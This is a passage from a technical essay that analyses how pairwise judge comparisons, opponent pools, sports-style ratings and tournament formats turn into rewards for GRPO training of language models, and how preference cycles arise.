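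Even so, a few dozen training steps with the method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.37 to 59.90 percent.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Copeland's method. In one version, the judge compares all pairs in the group, with up to eight votes per pair, and the majority's choice gets a single win. With enough votes, X would get two wins, Y one and Z none. But if q is the chance that X wins a majority vote against either rival, X's expected number of wins is 2q and Y's is about (1 − q) + 1, so X is ahead only if q is above two thirds. With a true preference of 51 percent, that takes about 460 votes per pair. With eight votes, Y would still have the higher expected reward.

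### Where the opponents come from

Opponents most often come from the group itself. They are about as good as the answers they are compared with, and Z leaves the pool when the policy stops writing it. The RRC paper (Wang et al.) criticizes this kind of pool because the opponents improve along with the policy, so the reward for an unchanged answer falls.

The proof adds a second term to the gradient to account for each update's effect on the opponents. GRPO never computes this term, because it treats the rewards as fixed numbers. Including it would make the whole gradient zero and leave nothing to learn from, since a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half. The target moves from step to step, but this doesn't distort the individual steps.

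Another option is a *greedy* reference, the answer the policy produces when it always chooses the most likely next token. RRC rewards each sampled answer with the judge's probability of preferring it to this reference. If the greedy answer is Z at first, Y scores 0.95 and X scores 0.51. Once the greedy answer changes to Y, Y scores 0.50 and X still scores 0.51. The order of X and Y therefore flips all at once, whereas with BRPO's random reference the rewards would on average change gradually, as they do with the group pool.

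A developer can also fix the opponents in advance. RRC's second version compares each answer with eight answers from a frozen reference policy and counts its wins. The table gives AlpacaEval results for policies that reason before answering, trained with judges of two sizes.

| opponents | 3-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge | training hours, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy answer | 31.4 | 35.8 | 10.5 |
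| current group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| eight frozen answers | 35.8 | 39.4 | 10.6 |
| current group, eight votes | 37.8 | 40.0 | 15.2 |
| eight frozen answers, eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 11.8 |

Both versions of RRC clearly beat the greedy baseline. More judging alone doesn't explain the gap, because the baseline reached only 32.8 with the smaller judge and as many judge calls as RRC. But the baseline also uses one opponent and bases its reward on probabilities, while RRC uses seven or eight opponents and counts wins. The source of the opponents may therefore explain little of the gap.

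Comparing opponents from the group with frozen answers comes closer to testing the effect of the opponents' source, but neither was clearly better. The frozen answers did slightly better with the larger judge and slightly worse with the smaller one. Wang and colleagues present them as the option that needs less computation for large groups, but here they required more judging. Eight sampled answers and eight frozen ones make 64 pairs to judge, against 28 in a round robin.

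Z never leaves the frozen pool, a drawback that doesn't appear in these averages. If the frozen model writes Z more than 2.2 percent of the time, training favours Y throughout.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, compare each new answer with one fixed answer per prompt. The fixed answer, which they call the "ground truth", is the best of n answers from the starting model, as chosen by a separate scoring model. The reward is the judge's probability that the new answer beats the fixed one, averaged over both orders of presentation. On a 70-billion-parameter model, this method, Pairwise-RL, scored 52.3 overall on an internal test, compared with 50.9 for ordinary scoring.

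With a smaller model, the team varied how it chose the reference answer. Using a single random answer gave a final score of 39.2, the best of five gave 40.7, the best of thirty gave 41.7 and the best of fifty gave 41.2. The team attributes the drop at fifty to the scoring model, whose top picks become less reliable as it chooses among more answers.

More surprisingly, the worst of five answers was a better reference than a random one, with a score of 40.1. Xu and colleagues suggest that a random answer is good for some prompts and bad for others, so the same reward means different things for different prompts. That is plausible, but the paper gives only one result per setting, so differences of about half a point could be due to chance.

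Finally, the opponents can be past checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved earlier in training. AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against all previous players in its league. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) cites this as a way to avoid cycling, since a program that plays only its current self tends to forget how to beat older strategies.

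Old checkpoints also keep old weaknesses in the pool. Suppose the first checkpoint wrote Z a third of the time and no later checkpoint writes it. If the program draws opponents equally from all the checkpoints, Z's share stays above 2.2 percent until there are 15 checkpoints. Until then, Y still earns a higher reward than X because it beats Z, even though the policy no longer writes Z.

### When the reference is too easy to beat

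A fixed reference gets easier to beat as the policy improves, and each win then carries less information. In the Bradley-Terry model, a small increase ε in the logarithm of an answer's strength raises its winning probability p by about p(1 − p)ε. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p). The number of matches needed to detect the improvement is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the change:

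p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)ε]² = 1 / [p(1 − p)ε²]

Detecting the same small improvement takes 4/ε² matches at a win rate of 50 percent and about 21/ε² at 95 percent, which is about 5.3 times as many. At 99 percent it takes about 25 times as many as at 50 percent. The formula is symmetrical, so a reference that wins 95 percent of its matches is as uninformative as one that loses 95 percent.

The effect on GRPO can be severe when the rewards are plain wins and losses. If each of eight answers has a 95 percent chance of beating the reference, all eight win in 66 percent of groups, and those groups produce no update. In most of the remaining groups, exactly one answer loses, and it gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it was as likely to win as the others.

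Xu and colleagues see saturation as a benefit. A policy that already beats the reference on some prompt can gain little more reward there, so training pushes it less toward exploiting the judge and concentrates on prompts where the contest is close. This works in their setup because the reward is a probability and the training method doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group. Dividing by that spread, as GRPO does, would undo the benefit.

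Benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent have the same problem. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the fixed opponent on Arena-Hard-v2.0. The best and worst models were poor choices, and a poor choice greatly reduced the benchmark's agreement with human rankings. The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. They also calculated that standard benchmarks have too few prompts to separate close competitors reliably.

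These results concern the ranking of finished models, but the same arithmetic applies in training. They suggest replacing a fixed reference opponent once the policy is much stronger than it. This makes the matches informative again, but it also changes what the win rate measures.

### How sports ratings correct for the schedule

Sports leagues often can't arrange for everyone to meet the same opponents, so their ratings give more credit for beating strong ones. Elo's system does this after every match. Let r_a and r_b be the logarithms of two players' Bradley-Terry strengths. Player a then wins with probability σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If S is 1 when a wins and 0 when b wins, the log-likelihood of the result is

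S · log σ(r_a − r_b) + (1 − S) · log(1 − σ(r_a − r_b))

Its derivative with respect to r_a is simply S − σ(r_a − r_b), the actual result minus the expected one. A small step of size η in that direction is the Elo update:

new r_a = r_a + η · (S − σ(r_a − r_b))

Player b's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, where A, B, C and D have strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, D gains 0.889η for beating A but only 0.667η for beating C.

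The ratings stop drifting when each player's wins match the number the ratings predict for its schedule. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that exactly one set of ratings does this, up to a constant, as long as the schedule links all the players. This set is also the maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model to the results.

When the model holds, the correction works perfectly. Suppose only three pairs play: A against B, A against D, and C against D. B wins a third of its matches and C wins two thirds, so the raw win rates rank C above B. But A beats B two to one, so B has half of A's strength. A beats D eight to one and C beats D two to one, so D has an eighth of A's strength and C has a quarter. The fit recovers strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D, which ranks B above C.

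The same procedure fails on the three poems. The table shows the ratings it gives on the chess scale, assuming enough matches to remove all luck.

| pairs that play | fitted ratings |
|---|---|
| X–Y and Y–Z | X is 7 points above Y, and Y is 512 above Z |
| X–Z and Y–Z | Y is 505 points above X, and X is 7 above Z |
| X–Y and X–Z | X is 7 points above Y and Z, which are equal |
| all three, equally often | Y is 107 points above X, and X is 123 above Z |

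Each of the first three fits reproduces the results of its own matches exactly, so a developer could not tell from those results that a different schedule would produce a different ranking. The last fit predicts that Y beats X 65 percent of the time, but the true figure is 49 percent.

The correction relies on the log-odds of winning adding up along a chain of opponents. The log-odds are 0.04 for X against Y and 2.94 for Y against Z, so they should be 2.98 for X against Z. X should therefore beat Z 95 percent of the time, but it actually wins 51 percent. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the log-odds fail to add up, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

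Cycles can cause this, but the poems contain none. Their results form one of a family of matrices that Bertrand and colleagues constructed to show that Elo can misrank players even when the results are perfectly transitive. Adding near-copies of a player to the pool can also quickly make Elo's predictions worse, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). Groups sampled from one policy are likely to contain near-copies.

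Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v, and setting the log-odds of i against j to u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j. If every v is 1, this is ordinary Elo. The two-number model can describe the poems exactly, with (u, v) equal to (0.04, 0) for X, (2.94, 1) for Y and (0, 1) for Z. X's v is zero because its chances don't depend on how good the sonnet is. This model describes the judge better, but GRPO needs one number per answer, and u and v don't determine whether X or Y should get the higher reward.

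### Is the win rate the right target?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue for accepting the win rate as the goal. Preference data record only which of two answers someone preferred. They say a measure of a policy based only on such data should meet two conditions. It should depend only on the probabilities that one answer is preferred to another, and it should average these over prompts, the policy's answers and the opponents according to how often each occurs. They prove that every such measure is an average of h(p), where p is the probability that the policy's answer beats its opponent and h is a function the developer chooses. When h(p) = p, the measure is the ordinary win rate.

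The theorem holds for any distribution of opponents, so it gives no reason to prefer one pool to another. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, every strictly increasing h and every pool lead to the same best policy. Otherwise, the pool can change which policy is best. For the poems, the policy with the highest win rate writes only Y if Z makes up more than 2.2 percent of the pool, and only X if Z makes up less.

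The threshold also depends on h. If h is the log-odds, it falls to 1.4 percent. If h is a step function that counts any probability above one half as a full win, the average becomes a Copeland score, and X is never behind.

Someone who thinks X is best because nothing beats it can therefore accept both conditions and choose the step function. The ordinary win rate suits a developer who cares about average performance against a known set of rivals, such as the models that users would otherwise choose. It is less suitable when the pool contains only the policy's own current outputs.

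A judge that scores each answer alone needs no opponents while the policy trains, but the developer has already chosen a pool of them when collecting the judge's training data. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on preference pairs to give each answer its own score, partly because scores from a judge that sees a whole set of answers can shift when the set changes. With such a judge, X and Y keep their scores when Z drops out of the group. But an ordinary scoring model is a Bradley-Terry fit to a collection of pairs, so its scores for X and Y depend on how often that collection paired each of them with Z. That pool stays the same however much the policy changes.

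## How tournament formats turn results into rewards

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, heard a player at a lawn tennis tournament complain after losing early and then seeing someone he knew to be weaker take the second prize. In 1883 Dodgson published a pamphlet on the problem, *Lawn Tennis Tournaments: The True Method of Assigning Prizes*.

According to *Lewis Carroll's proposed rules for tennis tournaments* (2020), the usual format in Carroll's day was the unseeded knockout, in which pairings are random and the loser of each match is eliminated. If the stronger player always wins, the best player takes first prize, but second prize goes to the best player in the other half of the draw. Carroll calculated that the second-best of 32 players has only a 16 in 31 chance of winning second prize. The odds are 12 to 1 against the best four players all getting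 the prizes they deserve.

In training, this unfairness can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose eight answers enter a random bracket and the judge never makes a mistake. Four of the seven places open to the second-best answer are in the opposite half from the best, so it reaches the final with probability 4/7. It loses in the semi-final with probability 2/7 and in the first round with probability 1/7.

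In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues turn the final ranking of N answers into rewards with the formula

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where the top answer has rank 0. Second place is worth 6/7. Four of the eight answers go out in round one and fill the bottom four ranks, so an answer that falls there gets at most 3/7. After GRPO's normalisation, 6/7 becomes an advantage of +1.09 and 3/7 becomes −0.22. If the second-best answer happens to meet the best one first, training makes it less likely. The seventh-best answer, if it happens to meet the eighth, gets at least 4/7 and becomes more likely.

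If only one answer is needed, the order of the others doesn't matter. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, run a tournament over candidate answers to pick one acceptable answer for the user. With a perfect judge, seven matches find the best of eight answers. A full ranking takes at least 16 matches, because eight answers have 40,320 possible orders and fifteen results can distinguish only 32,768. But GRPO needs a reward for every answer, so a tournament format for GRPO has to estimate the whole ranking.

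Dodgson's remedy was to list each player's "superiors", meaning everyone who had beaten that player or had beaten someone who did. Players with the same number of superiors played each other, and a player with three superiors was eliminated. In his worked example, the three best of 32 players win the three prizes, while the ordinary knockout would have given second prize to the fifth-best. Counting indirect superiors saves many matches, but it assumes that results never form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

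### What tournament research found

*Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) reviews the large literature on formats that need fewer matches. Early studies compared formats by how often the best player wins. H. A. David worked out exact probabilities for small tournaments in 1959, and he and two later authors found the single knockout least effective. Appleton (1995) found the same by simulation and ranked seeded double elimination and the double round robin highest. Scarf and colleagues (2009) simulated 32 football teams and also ranked the double round robin first and the knockout last.

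The study closest in size to a training group is by McGarry and Schutz (1997), who simulated eight players and looked at the whole ranking. The round robin, seeded double elimination and the seeded knockout performed best. A seeded draw keeps the strongest players apart in the early rounds. For eight players, the standard draw pairs seed 1 with 8, 4 with 5, 2 with 7 and 3 with 6, and seeds 1 and 2 can meet only in the final.

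In a Swiss-system tournament, no player is eliminated. Each round pairs players who have about the same number of points, and no pair meets twice. Appleton found the format weak, but *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) found it the best for a given number of matches, especially for recovering the full ranking of players.

One study simulated 32-player tournaments a million times under each of six sets of winning probabilities, and counted the pairs of players ranked in the wrong order. Five Swiss rounds take 80 matches, as many as a knockout in which the losers play on for the lower places. The Swiss ranking had fewer wrong pairs than the knockout ranking in 56 percent of tournaments when the winning probabilities were based on chess ratings, and in 94 percent when differences in skill were very large.

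They also found that playing every knockout match three times removed less than 8 percent of the wrong pairs. Two knockouts with different draws did better with a third fewer matches, so facing new opponents helps more than repeating matches. Seeding by the true order improved a format by up to 10 percent, but seeding by realistic past ratings did so by at most 3 percent.

A newly written answer doesn't even have past ratings. If a training program wants seeds, it has to spend matches on them.

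### ArenaRL's five formats

Zhang and colleagues compared five formats for training their travel-planning agent. In every match, the judge reads the two answers in both orders and scores each one, and the answer with the higher total wins. The formats differ in which answers they pair and in how they break ties when wins alone don't settle the ranking. The counts here are for groups of eight answers.

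The round robin takes 28 matches and ranks answers by their share of wins.

The single-reference format takes seven matches. The policy generates one answer greedily, which serves as the reference, and samples seven others. Each sampled answer is matched against the reference once, and the program ranks the sampled answers by their marks. The reference is placed in the same ranking by its average mark across all seven matches.

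The seeded knockout takes 14 matches. It first runs the seven single-reference matches to get seeds, then a seven-match bracket that pairs the top seed with the bottom one. Answers eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores.

Seeding mostly protects the best answers from an early exit. If we extend the running example to eight answers, each twice as strong as the next, the best answer loses its first match about 11 percent of the time in a random bracket. With correct seeding, it meets the weakest answer first and loses less than 1 percent of the time. Middle-ranked answers benefit less, since the fourth-best meets the fifth-best and loses one time in three.

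Double elimination also takes 14 matches. An answer that loses moves to a second bracket and is eliminated only if it loses again. This solves Dodgson's problem for second place, because if the judge makes no mistakes, the second-best answer can lose only to the best, so it wins the second bracket and reaches the final. The third-best answer is not guaranteed third place. Zhang and colleagues used a random draw for this format because seeding would have taken another seven matches.

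The Swiss format takes 12 matches, in three rounds of four. It ranks answers by wins and breaks ties by the total wins of each answer's opponents (the Buchholz score). With a perfect judge, the second-best answer always finishes with two wins and one loss, no matter which round it meets the best answer in. It therefore ranks second, third or fourth and always gets a positive advantage, which a random knockout doesn't guarantee.

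The table shows how the policies did after training with each format. The score is the average win rate against a stronger model's travel plans, according to two AI judges.

| format | matches per group of eight | win rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| none (before this training) | – | 16.4 |
| single reference | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
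| round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is nearly as good as a round robin and needs half as many matches. They attribute the weaker results of Swiss and double elimination to a lack of seeding or too few comparisons.

The test is too small to support that ordering. It has 250 tasks, so a win rate of around 30 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4. Ties were excluded, which makes the error a little larger. Every format clearly improved on 16.4, but the single reference and the round robin are only 5.1 points apart, little more than one standard error of the difference. The 0.4-point gap between the seeded knockout and the round robin is consistent with the two being equal, or with either being several points better.

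The ordering looks even less secure when the results are split by type of task. There were five types, with 50 tasks each. On searches for places near a given location, the seeded knockout scored 69.9, the round robin 66.3, Swiss 43.0 and the single reference 41.3. On the other four types, the averages were 23.2 for the seeded knockout, 24.5 for the round robin, 24.6 for Swiss and 24.4 for the single reference. The seeded knockout's whole lead over the single reference therefore comes from the location searches. The gap on those searches is too wide to be explained by the choice of 50 test tasks, but it may reflect a lucky training run, since only one result is reported per format.

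The better argument for a format with fewer matches is that it allows larger groups. With the seeded knockout, the win rate was 20.8 for groups of two, 32.5 for eight and 41.8 for sixteen. A knockout of sixteen answers needs 30 matches, about as many as a round robin of eight, which produced a policy that scored 32.9. The larger group's lead is about two standard errors, and it doesn't come from the place searches, where the score fell slightly. But the policy has to write twice as many answers, which takes a lot of compute for an agent that uses tools.

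Swiss pairing has done better elsewhere with AI judges. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine language models by how funny they are and measures how closely two judges' rankings agree, on a scale where 1 means identical orders. Average agreement was 0.861 for a Swiss schedule with 12 of the 36 possible pairs per prompt, 0.889 for the full round robin, and 0.806 for a schedule with eight pairs. However, a leaderboard can average over many prompts, while a training step has to rank each group from that group's matches alone.

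### Did the tournament make the difference?

ArenaRL's main result is the 41.8 percent for groups of sixteen. GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4 percent, the same as the policy before training, and GSPO, a related method, reached 17.2 percent.

Some of the 25-point gap, however, may come from what the judges were given rather than from the format. ArenaRL's judge receives the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, while the judge in the pointwise runs received only the answer. A fair test would give both judges the same material.

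On research reports, ArenaRL's policy won 64.3 percent of comparisons and GRPO's won 25.2 percent. These rates count only finished reports. ArenaRL's policy finished 99 percent of its reports and GRPO's finished 17 percent, compared with 32 percent before either kind of training. If an unfinished report counts as a loss, the win rates are about 64 percent for ArenaRL and 4 percent for GRPO. Much of what ArenaRL's policy learned was therefore to finish a report before running out of room, which is valuable but doesn't require a judge that can detect small differences in quality.

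The method also averaged 80.3 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO, so the benefit isn't limited to agent tasks. One of the two judges in the agent tests, Qwen3-Max, was also the training judge. People agreed with the AI verdicts 73.9 percent of the time, which is reassuring, but the judges could still have seen a gain where people would not.

### Tournament-GRPO's repeated brackets

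In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues run several random brackets and add up each answer's points to deal with the luck of the draw. For each bracket, the program shuffles the eight answers and pairs them off. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winner gets one point and moves on to the next round. A bracket takes seven calls to the judge and gives the champion 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the rest nothing.

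At the end, the method rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, adds a point for correct formatting, and passes the result to GRPO. A second version shows the judge four answers at once and lets two advance. It stops when two answers remain, after only three calls to the judge.

More repeats average out the luck, but they don't turn a bracket into a round robin. With a perfect judge, the expected points per bracket, from the best answer to the worst, are

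3, 1.43, 1, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14, 0

Even if the bracket were repeated endlessly, the best answer would be far ahead and the others close together. GRPO would turn these totals into advantages of +2.32 for the best answer, +0.61 for the second and +0.14 for the third, and the fourth answer's advantage would already be negative. A round robin would give the top four +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, so the bracket concentrates the update more on the champion. In the version with groups of four, a perfect judge would let the two best answers through every time, so they would always get the same reward.

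Yang and colleagues trained one policy for each number of repeats. The table gives scores on their benchmark of research reports after one and two passes through the training data.

| repeats | pairs, first pass | pairs, second pass | groups of four, first pass | groups of four, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
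| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

As reported earlier, the round robin scored 46.25 and 50.57 in the same setup.

In the first column, the scores rise to 52.3 and then fall to 46.3 as the number of repeats increases. By the second pass the order has reversed, and four repeats score seven points higher than three. If only averaging mattered, the scores should rise with the number of repeats and then level off.

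Yang and colleagues suggest that pairs work better early in training, when the answers differ a lot and pairs sort them sharply, and that gentler selection from larger groups works better later. They may be right, but with a single repeat, the larger groups were already ahead after the first pass, by 48.8 to 42.4.

A simpler explanation is that training runs differ by several points by chance, since each score comes from a single run. After the first pass, the ten tournament runs average 47.1, with a standard deviation of about 4. If that spread came from chance rather than the settings, the best of ten runs would on average score about 53, 6 points above the mean, and the actual best scored 52.3.

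The best tournament run beat the round robin by 6.0 points after the first pass and by 4.5 after the second, but each figure compares the best of ten runs with a single round-robin run. The average tournament run was ahead by 0.9 and 1.2 points. These scores don't show that three repeats are better than four, or that tournaments beat round robins by 6 points.

Better evidence for the tournaments comes from a second judge that wasn't used in training. It graded four of the tournament policies after the first pass and gave them between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round-robin policy, although the training judge had put at least one of the four nearly 4 points behind. Yang and colleagues repeated this grading three times and got almost identical scores, which shows that the grading is consistent but not how much results would vary between training runs. On a medical benchmark, the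 tournament policies scored between 51.1 and 52.5 and the round-robin policy scored 51.7, so there was no real difference.

The results suggest that a few random brackets train a policy about as well as a round robin, and possibly better. Two brackets take 14 calls to the judge instead of 28, though the time saved was proportionally smaller, at 63 hours instead of 89.

One training example also shows how much luck a bracket can contain. Yang and colleagues use it to show that the reward separates a good answer from a poor one, which it may do. The bracket was run twice for one group of answers, and the top answer had a total of 3 points. A champion earns 3 points per bracket, so the two brackets must have had different champions, and each champion must have lost its first match in the other bracket.

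### Ranking answers as they arrive

A bracket also can't finish until the slowest answer is ready. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each answer, as soon as the policy has written it, with three earlier ones: the current best, the current worst and the one in the middle. Eight answers need at most 18 matches and sixteen need at most 42, so the maximum grows linearly with the size of the group.

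Raw win rates would be misleading because the program chooses the opponents. Zhou and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry strengths to the results, which corrects for which opponents each answer faced, as chess ratings do. An answer that won every match would get an infinite strength, so the fit includes a penalty that pulls all strengths towards the average. The program then rescales the log strengths to run from 0 to 1.

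They use these tournaments only for mathematics and programming problems where a checking program has marked every answer in the group correct or every answer wrong. Such a group normally produces no update, so the judge compares the reasoning instead. Results on competition problems improved by an average of 7.6 percent compared with training with the checker alone.

GRPO compares each solution's reward with the group average. Training therefore makes below-average solutions less likely even when all eight in a group are correct, and makes the most convincing ones more likely even when all eight are wrong. The reported gains suggest that the judge's assessments of the reasoning were useful often enough to outweigh these risks.

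### What ranks throw away

ArenaRL's conversion from ranks to rewards gives every group of eight the same advantages (±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22), so near-ties produce full-sized updates.

GRPO's division by the group's spread already causes much of this, as the comparison of scores and win rates showed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that ranks and ordinary GRPO are equivalent in groups of two, because the division keeps only the sign of the difference. The paper also shows that the division can change the result of training. In a task with a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted the predicted final mix of answers by up to 0.19, and policies with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

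Leaving out the division, as this paper recommends, doesn't help with rank rewards. The ranks from 0 to 7 always have the same spread, so it only rescales every update by the same factor.

If eight answers are equally good, their order is luck. The resulting noise averages out over many groups, but repeating the matches within a group doesn't reduce it. After a hundred brackets, the eight totals would be close together relative to their size, but rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would stretch the remaining differences back to the full range. Repeats help only in groups whose answers differ in quality, which may be another reason why Tournament-GRPO didn't improve steadily with more repeats.

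Slight preferences cause a different problem, because collecting more votes can exaggerate them. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time. If the reward is that probability and GRPO's division is left out, the longer answer has an advantage of +0.05. If the reward is the rank after one verdict, the advantage is +1 or −1, and the longer answer averages +0.10. If the rank depends on a majority of 101 votes, the longer answer wins 84 percent of the time and averages +0.69. The judge's preference is the same in all three cases, but the majority vote pushes training towards length almost fourteen times as hard as the probability does.

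The argument for using ranks is that the distances between scores often mean little. *GOPO* (2026) trains on ranks instead of a reward model's raw scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the reasoning that reward models learn from pairs, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. A gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality for some answers and nothing for others. In one of GOPO's experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on ranks matched the final validation reward of ordinary GRPO earlier in training. At that point it won 52 percent of comparisons with the finished GRPO model, so the two were about equal in quality even though the rank-trained model had less training.

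*HumorGen* (2026), which trains a model to write jokes, makes the opposite argument. Its developers first computed advantages from Elo ratings because the distances between ratings show how strongly the judge prefers one joke to another, which ranks don't preserve. But a few jokes were rated far above the rest, so the median advantage was −0.48. Switching to ranks moved the median to zero.

Using ranks instead of scores can help or hurt, depending on why an answer is far ahead. Suppose one answer in a group of eight scores much higher than the other seven, which are tied. Ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Ranks reduce the leader's advantage to +1.53 and spread the tied answers from +1.09 down to −1.53 in an arbitrary order. This limits the damage if the high score is a reward model error, but if the answer really is that much better, it weakens the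 most useful signal in the group and adds noise to the rest.

This defence is stronger for raw scores than for tournament results. A reward model can give one answer an extremely high score, but win rates always lie between 0 and 1, even without conversion to ranks. Win rates also show whether an answer won narrowly or easily, if the judge has compared each pair often enough. The logarithms of Bradley-Terry strengths have no such limit, so ranks, or a penalty like the one in Reasoning Arena, are more useful there.

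## Preference cycles: real intransitivity or chance errors

If E beats F, F beats G and G beats E, no ranking can match all three results, because the answer ranked first will have lost to one ranked below it. Some developers treat such a cycle as a judging mistake and delete one of the three results before computing the rewards. That helps if one of the results was a mistake. But if the judge would give the same three verdicts again, deleting one discards information the developer asked the judge for.

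### Weak and strong transitivity

A judge whose verdicts vary can be consistent to different degrees. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that its majority preferences never run in a circle. If the judge prefers E to F at least half the time, and F to G at least half the time, it must also prefer E to G at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* adds that the preference between E and G must be at least as firm as either of the other two:

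P(E beats G) ≥ the larger of P(E beats F) and P(F beats G)

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. In the running example, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.667 each, and A beats C with probability 0.800. The three poems satisfy only the weak condition, because the judge slightly prefers X to Y but X beats Z far less often than Y does.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests models on seven moral principles, uses a version of transitivity with an adjustable threshold, λ. This version requires a single order that the judge follows in every pair with probability at least λ. Setting λ to one half gives weak transitivity, and higher values also limit how often the judge may contradict that order.

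Only a failure of weak transitivity shows that the judge's underlying preferences contain a cycle, which is what "intransitivity" means here. A cycle in one set of results is much weaker evidence of intransitivity, because it can also arise by chance.

### Where cycles come from

Random error is the simplest cause of cycles in match results. For example, a judge may prefer A to B to C overall, but still pick C over A in one match out of five. If that happens in a round where A beats B and B beats C, the results form a cycle even though the judge's underlying preferences don't.

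A judge that weighs several qualities can produce a cycle without making a mistake. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers to an open-ended question.

| | rigour | vividness | richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | best | middle | worst |
| F | middle | worst | best |
| G | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a judge compares answers on rigour, vividness and richness, and prefers whichever is better on at least two. Answer E beats F on rigour and vividness, F beats G on rigour and richness, and G beats E on vividness and richness. Each verdict is reasonable, but the preferences form a cycle because different qualities decide each match.

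The same table also shows how disagreement between people can produce a cycle. Its three qualities can stand for three readers, each of whom cares about only one quality. The first reader ranks the answers E, F, G, the second G, E, F, and the third F, G, E. Each reader is consistent, but two of the three prefer E to F, two prefer F to G, and two prefer G to E. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it leaves the group without a Condorcet winner. A judge trained on such readers' majority choices would learn the cycle.

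A single language model may also behave like a group of readers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that these models learn first from text by millions of people with incompatible values, then from annotators who may apply different standards. They suggest that a model's verdicts come from several consistent rankings, and that the ranking it uses varies from one call to the next.

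### How many cycles to expect by chance

The three matches between three answers can end in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a judge that tosses a coin for every match produces a cycle in 25 percent of triples. Four answers require six matches, which can end in 64 ways. Only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking, so coin tosses produce at least one cycle in 62.5 percent of four-answer round robins. With eight answers, the figure exceeds 99.9 percent. The share of groups with a cycle is therefore meaningless unless we know the size of the groups.

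A judge with consistent underlying preferences also produces many cycles. If it follows the Bradley-Terry model, a single round robin among A, B and C contains a cycle 17.8 percent of the time. Adding a fourth option, D, raises the chance of at least one cycle to 41 percent.

The number of cyclic triples can be worked out from the win counts alone. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so

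cyclic triples = all triples − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over the answers

Suppose answers A, B, C and D are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the stronger answer wins every match except that D beats A. The win counts are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the formula gives 4 − 2 = 2 cyclic triples. As *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains, Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency* divides this number by the largest possible number and subtracts the result from 1. Four answers can have at most two cyclic triples, so this one upset lowers the coefficient to 0. In groups this small, a developer can learn little about the judge from the coefficient without averaging it over many prompts.

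### A test based on the direction of cycles

Chance cycles have a property that real ones lack, at least if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Let a, b and c be the strengths of three answers. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is

a/(a+b) · b/(b+c) · c/(c+a) = abc / [(a+b)(b+c)(c+a)]

In the opposite direction, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The numerators are then b, c and a, and the product is the same, so the two directions are equally likely however unequal the answers are. With strengths of 8, 4 and 2, each direction has a probability of 8.9 percent.

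Suppose the program asks one of the three readers at random for each match between E, F and G. Then E beats F, F beats G and G beats E with probability 2/3 each. A round robin produces a cycle in this direction with probability 8/27 and in the opposite direction with probability 1/27, so a third of round robins produce a cycle, and eight out of nine of those cycles run in the first direction.

A developer can therefore judge the same three answers repeatedly and count how many cycles run in each direction. For E, F and G, thirty round robins would give about ten cycles. If both directions were equally likely, nine or more of the ten would run the same way only about 2 percent of the time.

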